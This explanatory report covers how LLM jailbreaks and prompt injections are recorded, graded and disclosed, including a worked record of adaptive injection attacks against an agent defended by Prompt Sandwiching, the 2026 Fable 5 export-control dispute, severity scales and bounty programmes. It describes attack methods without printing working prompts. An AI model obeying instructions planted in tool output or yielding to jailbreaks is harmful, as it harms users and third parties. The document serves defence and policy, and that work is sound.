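**The AI Incident Database** records events, with volunteers and editors grouping news stories and other reports about the same event under one number. It passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Incident 1 is about YouTube Kids, whose automated filtering let disturbing videos reach young children. Many entries, like this one, involve a system that failed without anyone attacking its model. The database includes only events that someone has made public, so it misses attacks that companies discover but don't disclose.

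### What system cards add

The main source on how well a particular model resists attack is the system card that its developer publishes with it. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave injection success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and results with and without extra safeguards. The catalogues above are not a good source for this, since an ATLAS technique or a CVE record has no comparable figures.

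However, a card describes the model at launch, and the developer chooses the tests. Anthropic's published injection success rate for Claude Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, after the company added new attacks, so the first figure is now outdated. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of attacker it had used in training.

Cards also tend to report averages over many attacks and seldom list each weakness under its own identifier, so outsiders can't easily follow a weakness from discovery to repair or check whether it has come back in a later version. Developers have good reason to withhold working attack texts, but outsiders then can't repeat the test.

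### A complete record

A useful record of a weakness and its mitigation has to combine information that these sources record separately. The following example covers Prompt Sandwiching, the defence that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and uses Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini. The numbers of cases are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

| Field | Entry |
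|---|---|
| System and version | GPT-5 Mini, working as an agent in AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office settings |
| Weakness | The agent obeys instructions planted in text that its tools return |
| Threat model | An outsider controls part of that text, sees how the agent responds and can revise the text up to 800 times per case, without access to the weights |
| Mitigation | Prompt Sandwiching. The agent completed 75% of ordinary tasks with it and 72% without |
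| Static test | One hand-written template on 80 cases: 0 successes with the defence, 0 without |
| Adaptive retest | A search program in which a language model rewrites the injections, on 80 cases: 55 successes with the defence (69%), 60 without (75%). When it succeeded, it typically needed 38 queries |
| Judge | Program code checks whether the attacker's action took place. The researchers also checked successes by hand |
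| Severity | Not graded. It depends on the agent's permissions; one injection against this defence aimed to add an outsider to a company's Slack workspace |
| Remaining risk | High wherever the agent can do harm without approval. The search had one run per case, and more runs would probably succeed more often |
| Date | October 2025. Repeat when the model, the defence or the best available attacker changes |

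Suppose the developer had stopped after the static test. The record would show 80 attacks and no successes. By the rule of three, the true success rate would seem to be below about 4%, and a manager might reasonably let the agent send messages without approval. That estimate is correct, but it applies only to the one template tested. An attacker who could revise the text would have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the same cases.

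The record should also include the result without the defence. Here that was also zero, so the static test is no evidence that Prompt Sandwiching had any effect. In the adaptive test, the defence may have stopped five of 60 attacks, but results vary enough between runs of the search that this could be chance. In the contest with human attackers, 0.2% of submissions on one office task beat GPT-5 Mini at its medium reasoning setting, whether or not the defence was in place.

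On Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the static test makes Prompt Sandwiching look useful when it isn't. The template succeeded in 35% of cases without the defence and 25% with it, so the defence appears to stop more than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. However, the adaptive search succeeded in every case, with or without the defence. If only static test results are recorded, readers can therefore miss a serious risk on one model and believe that a defence has a benefit it doesn't have on another.

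The record above still has gaps. "GPT-5 Mini" is a product name, and a company can change the model behind it, so a developer's internal record should give the exact dated version. It should also keep the successful injections under restricted access, so that testers can rerun them after each update.

### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two articles that bear directly on this work.

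Article 15 requires *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure to a level appropriate to their purpose. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't require testing against a particular attack or set a minimum score.

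The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, has postponed this duty. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply, so a system like the one in the record above could pass if the standards allow static tests instead of requiring adaptive attacks.

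Article 55 is much more explicit. It covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Their technical documentation must describe the adversarial testing in detail, but it goes to the authorities and need not be public.

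Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments kept the Act's basic approach.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to testing their models for systemic risks, making safeguards robust under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and giving the AI Office a report on each model. They also promise to send a first report of any serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

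### What the law requires in the United States

American law has moved away from a general duty to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-teaming results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, names adversarial testing and red-teaming but doesn't require them. A company that discovers its own violation through such testing can use this as a defence in court. This gives companies a reason to test and to keep dated records, since they would have to prove how they found the problem.

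California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect the same month. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers choose which tests to run, so a company could comply without publishing the results of any adaptive attack.

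## How is the severity of a jailbreak graded?

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks. The company then drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks, and other organisations have proposed their own.

### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a summary of mostly second-hand press reports.

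On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

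The two sides described the jailbreak differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak that enabled harmful uses. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. CNAS writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

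After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution.

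This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique could have unlocked, because a report covers only the tasks its finders tried. The comparison is also fair only if the weaker models got no more help than Fable 5 did, since a model can find a flaw much more easily when the tester already knows which file to show it.

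Before access returned, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

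The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said his department and the company had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox. The agreement ended the ban but did not settle how serious the original jailbreak had been.

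### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so developers and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a common scale. Anthropic published an early version after the models returned, under the name *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

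| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools or other models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
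| Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a technique might need days of careful prompting but produce an exploit that few human experts could write.

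Anthropic also lowers the score on the first axis, capability gain, when many of the outputs are wrong. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only three are real, an attacker who can't tell which three has gained little, and one who can already has much of the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

The graders add up the four scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

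A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero gets level 0 and isn't scored on the other three axes. Without this rule, a harmless jailbreak could get a high total. For example, someone might post a prompt that works every time and gets a model to explain dozens of attacks, all of them already explained in standard textbooks. The prompt would score high on three of the four axes because it is broad, easy to use and public, even though it gives attackers nothing new.

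There is also a mathematical reason for the rule. If each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by some factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But a score of zero then multiplies the danger by one instead of by zero, so a separate rule is needed to account for the fact that a jailbreak with no capability gain adds no danger.

Graders may raise the level that the total gives but may not lower it. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response, the lack of a quick fix, and a jailbreak that is worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to argue away an embarrassing result. However, the developer can still give low scores on the axes in the first place, and a zero for capability gain determines the result regardless of the other scores.

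If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is correct, the finding would score zero or close to it on capability gain. A government official who doubted that account could now dispute that score and ask which models Anthropic had used for comparison.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is software that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could make a vulnerable server download and run malicious code just by sending it a line of text that Log4j would record. The flaw became public in December 2021.

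If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew how, the capability gain would have been large, since Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool or model could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak, with the same result, drops to level 0 because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

The 2021 case also shows why graders need discretion to raise a level. If the technique had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, and its total could have made it look fairly minor. But Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include the discovery of a new, critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, and Log4Shell fits that description.

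### CVSS, the scale for software flaws

The model for these proposals is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Its main number, the *base score*, combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with how much damage they can do. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

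impact = 6.42 × ( 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) )

AV is the attacker's route to the system, AC the complexity of the attack, PR the privileges it needs, and UI whether it needs a user's help. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard assigns a number to each possible answer. If anyone can easily attack over the internet, without an account or a user's help, exploitability is

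8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

A serious loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. If the flaw exposes all the system's data but does no other damage, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The two parts add up to 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and rates "high". If the attacker can also alter the data and shut the system down, the impact rises to 5.87 and the base score to 9.8, which CVSS rates "critical".

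*CoSA* (2026) explains that CVSS base scores are meant to stay the same over time and across installations. Log4Shell still has its original base score of 10.0, although software companies released fixes years ago. The base score describes how severe a flaw is wherever it remains, whereas Anthropic's scale describes how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also lists separate CVSS metrics for changes over time and for the user's circumstances, but organisations often rely on the base score alone.

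Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. It now uses a decision procedure that also accounts for factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

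Jailbreak scales could be misused in the same way. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A level on Anthropic's scale can help the developer decide how quickly to respond, but a company that uses the model still has to consider which systems and data the model can access there.

### Other scales for jailbreaks

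0DIN, a bug-bounty programme run by Mozilla, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a fixed formula:

score = 10 × ( 0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD )

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of harmful subjects to which someone can adapt the technique, and FD measures how fully the replies deliver the forbidden content. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average FD of 80%, so its score is 6.95.

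This score is easier to reproduce than Anthropic's because most of it comes from counting, but the formula has no term for what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that works on all three subjects with a fidelity of 100%, but only on the most capable of the ten models, scores 6.65. One that works on all ten models but only two subjects, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 7.5. The first could easily be more dangerous if that one model can do things that the other nine can't.

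A technique that also works on several rival models scores higher on 0DIN's scale. It can score lower on Anthropic's, because the capability gain is smaller if those models can already give attackers the same help.

CNAS proposes that the US government grade jailbreaks on four axes. *Universality* and *unlocks* roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, and *diffusion* measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The more distinctive fourth axis, *depth*, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to agents. That extension matters a great deal because a cyberattack can require many steps.

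In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members already share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, through a system it runs, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A shared scale would help members who receive such a report see how urgent the sender thinks it is.

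| Scale | What raises the grade | Does it compare the output with what attackers can already get? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Easy exploitation, serious damage | No |
| Anthropic's CJS | New capability, breadth, ease of use, public availability | Yes |
| 0DIN | More vendors, models and subjects affected, fuller answers | No |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, dangerous output, wide diffusion | Yes |

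### A baseline that moves

Because a jailbreak is graded against existing tools, its level can fall even if no one fixes it. A jailbreak at level 3 today may drop to level 0 if a new open-weight model can find the same software flaws.

The case for a moving baseline is that stopping one model from giving help does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it still hinders defenders. A fixed baseline would also fill the upper severity levels with old jailbreaks that are no longer urgent.

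One developer's weak safeguards can lower the grades of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. Grok 4.5, for example, was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Suppose a jailbroken Grok can do some dangerous task, and someone then jailbreaks a better-protected model to do the same. If graders count the jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, the second jailbreak adds no new capability, and any developer can cite the least careful developer's model to argue that a jailbreak of its own is less severe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a related point in its subtitle, which describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model".

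Graders could avoid much of this by comparing a jailbreak only with help that people can get without breaking another model's safeguards. They should in any case record the date and the tools they compared it with, so that others can tell whether the level fell because of a repair or a new competitor. The level can also rise. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score as soon as someone posts it online.

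### Should developers grade themselves?

Developers have reason to prefer a low grade, since a high one could bring bad publicity, expensive repairs or, after June, a government order. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

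Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility and suggests that a body such as OWASP should run it. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.

Developers can reply that they know the most about their own models and can test a report the same day. Software companies commonly grade flaws in their own products, and they don't always rate them as less severe than outside graders do. Microsoft, for example, rated the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot as more severe than the US National Vulnerability Database did.

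The stronger reply is to have someone else repeat the test. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from across the industry, and then grade the risk. Government testers could compare several companies' models and, with no product of their own to protect, would have less reason than a company to play a problem down. They would still need a published procedure, because a government can overreact.

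### Would two graders agree?

The two organisations that rated EchoLeak used a mature system with fixed categories, whereas Anthropic's axes leave more to judgement. One grader might think a jailbroken model speeds up an expert "significantly", while another thinks the expert would have finished nearly as fast alone. If one grader scores every axis one point higher than the other, their totals differ by four, which could easily put the jailbreak at a different level.

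To measure how large this problem is, several teams could independently score the same past jailbreaks. The scale's designers could then rewrite the axis with the most disagreement.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores individual replies on two dimensions, *legitimization* (roughly, making a harmful aim seem acceptable) and *enablement* (helping to achieve it). Several language models assign the scores, and the researchers calibrated them against human labels. This method could make the evidence for a severity grade more consistent, but the scores don't measure how much more a reply lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow.

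Rough agreement between graders may be enough when a developer has to choose between two reports. The developer mainly needs to know which is worse, and both graders may give the same answer even if their totals differ. Precise agreement matters more when a particular level triggers an automatic response, such as suspending a model. Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

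### Biological and chemical misuse

Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, and developers have not agreed on a scale for jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. The scales from 0DIN and CNAS can cover any subject. FAR.AI's prices cover these weapons, but they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find rather than how much harm its output could do.

Anthropic's axes could be adapted, since any jailbreak can be graded on how much new help it gives, how widely it works and who can get hold of it. But capability gain would be much harder to score. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see within minutes whether it works, but nobody can safely check a recipe for a dangerous pathogen that way. Graders would have to rely on expert opinion or harmless substitute experiments.

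The zero rule is also less reassuring in biology. Log4Shell became less dangerous after 2021 partly because defenders could install a patch, and publicity helped them learn that they needed it. If instructions for making a pathogen become public, a jailbreak that reveals them no longer adds anything, but people have no comparable fix for the pathogen. A level 0 jailbreak could therefore still give detailed help with a catastrophic attack, and a developer would have good reason to block it even if the same instructions were available elsewhere.

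## How do outside researchers report a jailbreak?

The person who finds a jailbreak often doesn't work for the model's developer, which can't grade or fix the jailbreak until it learns of it. Software companies have had a routine for handling outside reports of security flaws for decades. AI companies have adopted parts of this routine, but several of the largest exclude jailbreaks from it.

### How software security does it

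Someone who finds a flaw in a program could publish it immediately, but that would tell attackers how to use it before anyone could install a repair. If the finder tells only the company, the company may never get around to a repair. *Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company.
2. Both sides keep it secret for a limited time, typically a few months. This period is the *embargo*.
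3. The company repairs the flaw and releases an update.
4. The finder or the company publishes the details, so that users know why they need the update.

The approaching publication gives the company a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* cites research finding that disclosure by outsiders made companies fix flaws much faster. US federal civilian agencies must already have a disclosure process like this, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software manufacturers to have one from December 2027.

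A flaw can affect many companies, and one that publishes early exposes the other companies' customers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has dealt with this problem since 1988. It receives reports, alerts the affected companies, helps arrange a common embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available.

Many companies also run bug bounties. They may add a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

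### Following one jailbreak

In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave of FAR.AI argued that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. To see how far that is true, suppose a biologist called Lena finds a prompt that gets Claude to answer almost any question about biological weapons. The prompt also works on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. She wants all four companies to fix the problem and hopes to write about it later.

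The best-paid way for an outside researcher to report a jailbreak to Anthropic is through the closed programme described in the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. She has to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. If Anthropic accepts her, she gets free access to its latest protected model and a set of harmful questions that her jailbreak must get the model to answer. Under the terms of May 2026, she can earn up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. But she may not discuss the jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

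A researcher who won't sign a bounty programme's agreement can still report universal jailbreaks on biological threats through an Anthropic form, which was online in January (Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*). Anthropic's policy for its ordinary security bounty also gives an email address for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the case when they write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to disclose a jailbreak. However, Anthropic doesn't offer payment for reports sent either way, or commit to fixing the problem by a set date.

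OpenAI has a similar closed programme. In July 2026 it made its temporary contest on biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI (2026). The permanent programme began with GPT-5.6 and is meant to cover later models too. Lena would again have to apply and sign an NDA. The earlier contest's NDA covered every prompt, reply, finding and message (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)).

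OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March, excludes jailbreaks. The company may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty accepts prompt injections only if they work at least half the time. That makes reports easier to check, but an injection that works one time in three can do a lot of damage if an attacker emails it to thousands of people.

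Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks, though the company encourages people to report them in other ways, according to SecurityWeek. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools inside Google's product. They could mark a reply as unsafe or report it as illegal, but had nowhere to explain a method that works on many requests. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, excludes model issues from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them.

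These are the main terms that the developers had published by August 2026:

| Programme | Who may take part | Top reward for a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they belong to it |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
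| OpenAI, biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, replies or findings |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Anyone | Jailbreaks excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | – |
| Google, SpaceXAI and Meta | – | Jailbreaks excluded | – |

Two years earlier, Lena would have had even fewer options. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's replies.

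Smaller companies often have no process. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The study reports that 27% of companies put jailbreaking in scope, 71% prompt injection and 90% model extraction, but these percentages must refer only to the few companies that addressed the subject.

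### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak. Anyone can submit a finding to the programme without signing an NDA and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. If Lena's prompt had made Fable 5 help with cyberattacks instead of biological weapons, she could have warned all four companies and published her work later.

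Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because the government's order gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handles cyber jailbreaks well. Stricter rules also make practical sense in biology, since no patch can undo the publication of a pathogen's recipe. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it is a much weaker reason for forbidding Lena to say, after the repair, that she had found a jailbreak.

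The cyber programme is Anthropic's most open channel, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall that Anthropic once warned that some researchers might sell jailbreaks on a black market if legitimate channels didn't pay well.

The right channel for reporting a chemical jailbreak is less clear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's closed programme as covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too, but the published terms mention only biological threats. Someone with a chemical jailbreak would probably have to use the email address.

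### Legal protection for testers

Lena may break a developer's usage rules just by testing her prompt, since she has to ask for harmful material. The developer could close her account or, in principle, sue her.

Anthropic's security bounty offers a safe harbour to people who research vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules. But the May 2026 policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it isn't clear that the safe harbour would protect someone who reports one (Anthropic). The company also reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith. Even a clear promise from Anthropic would not stop another developer from suing a researcher for testing that developer's model.

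The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for better reporting of AI flaws and listed the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three main obstacles. The evidence of some flaws is itself illegal. For example, a researcher who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime by keeping or sending the result, and few reporting forms explain what to do instead.

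### The case that reporting is broken

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

One unanswered email doesn't show how often companies ignore such reports, and xAI may have acted on this one without telling the finder. But he had no way to know, and no one else to report it to. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts there, has no guarantee that a company will act on its findings.

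Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some companies don't respond to jailbreak reports. If a company acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the victims can cite the report as proof that the company knew about it. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited such liability, but later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but there is no direct evidence that any company ignores reports for this reason.

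Their objection to the NDAs has better support, because the terms are public. Secrecy under the two closed programmes can last forever, whereas in ordinary coordinated disclosure it ends. It is also unclear whether Lena could tell Google about a prompt she had already submitted to OpenAI, so the jailbreaks that affect the most companies may be the hardest to report to all of them. Some researchers avoid the NDAs by posting their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before any developer has a fix.

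### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle reports of jailbreaks, as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. A researcher could send it a single report at any time of year. The organisation would check who the researcher is, have specialists assess the model's answers, and grade the jailbreak by a standard that all the developers had helped to write. It would then alert the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

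After an embargo, Lena could publish her work under her own name and collect a reward from a fund financed by the developers. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

Until such a body exists, they ask developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. They also want NDAs to let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed.

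Under CNAS's plan, two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, would receive reports and decide when it was safe to publish them. Both already know how to handle dangerous information. But developers may be less willing to share what they learn with a government that can take their models offline, and foreign researchers may not want to send their findings to an American intelligence agency.

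### Reasons for keeping jailbreaks quiet

Publishing a jailbreak is riskier in some ways than publishing an ordinary software flaw. A software update removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, but a jailbreak that has stopped working on one model may still work on another company's model, or on downloaded weights that nobody can recall. Attackers may also find a new wording that gets past the repair. A few months of secrecy may therefore not be enough.

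Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. The NDAs they propose would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. They want the public to know that a jailbreak existed, roughly how it worked and whether the developer fixed it. A rough description could give a skilled attacker ideas, but customers and governments can't judge a developer's safeguards if every failure stays secret.

Google objects that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a programme for individual bugs is the wrong format. OpenAI used to make the same argument on its Bugcrowd page, writing that model safety issues are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, as Anthropic does, so a bounty can work at least for a narrow and serious class of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of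 jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic took less than three weeks to complete its repair in June.

The objection is stronger for minor jailbreaks. If a company paid for every prompt that made its chatbot swear, its staff would get more reports than they could handle, and fixing the response to one prompt would hardly improve the model. But a rule that excludes all jailbreaks also excludes the few that matter most.

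More open channels would also bring in more bad reports. At a forum in July, participants told the CVE Program that AI tools were already producing more reports of software flaws and adding to the work of checking them. A clearing house would face the same problem, and few people are qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

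### FLARE-AI

Researchers can use FLARE-AI, a free website released on 1 July 2026, to prepare one report for several recipients. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Three accepted anonymous reports, and the 12 systems' forms had between 7 and 53 questions. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

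Lena would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the last answer is yes, the site directs her to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six are required, and a full report has up to 30. The site then suggests recipients and produces a file that their software can read. By default it doesn't store the report, which reduces the risk of theft.

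One option is to report the jailbreak to CERT/CC. Its experts review the report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also publish a notice or assign a CVE number, although jailbreaks fit the CVE rules badly. CERT/CC is the closest thing Lena has to a single way to reach all four developers. She should report to it before signing an NDA, because afterwards she may need a company's permission.

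At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't make a company respond to them. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Their testing is evidence that people can use FLARE-AI, but the developers leave it to future research to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

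### Sharing between developers

Lena's warning could also spread if the first company passed it on. Meserole testified to the US Congress in June 2026 that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats (*The AI Security Landscape*). The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement covered three of the four companies in Lena's case but not the maker of Grok.

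Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share. Competitors who exchange information privately can get into legal trouble even when their purpose is safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Forum's members share. The FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, though confidential exchanges would leave little public evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Even a yearly count of shared jailbreaks and the fixes that followed would show whether a report to one company helps protect the others' users.
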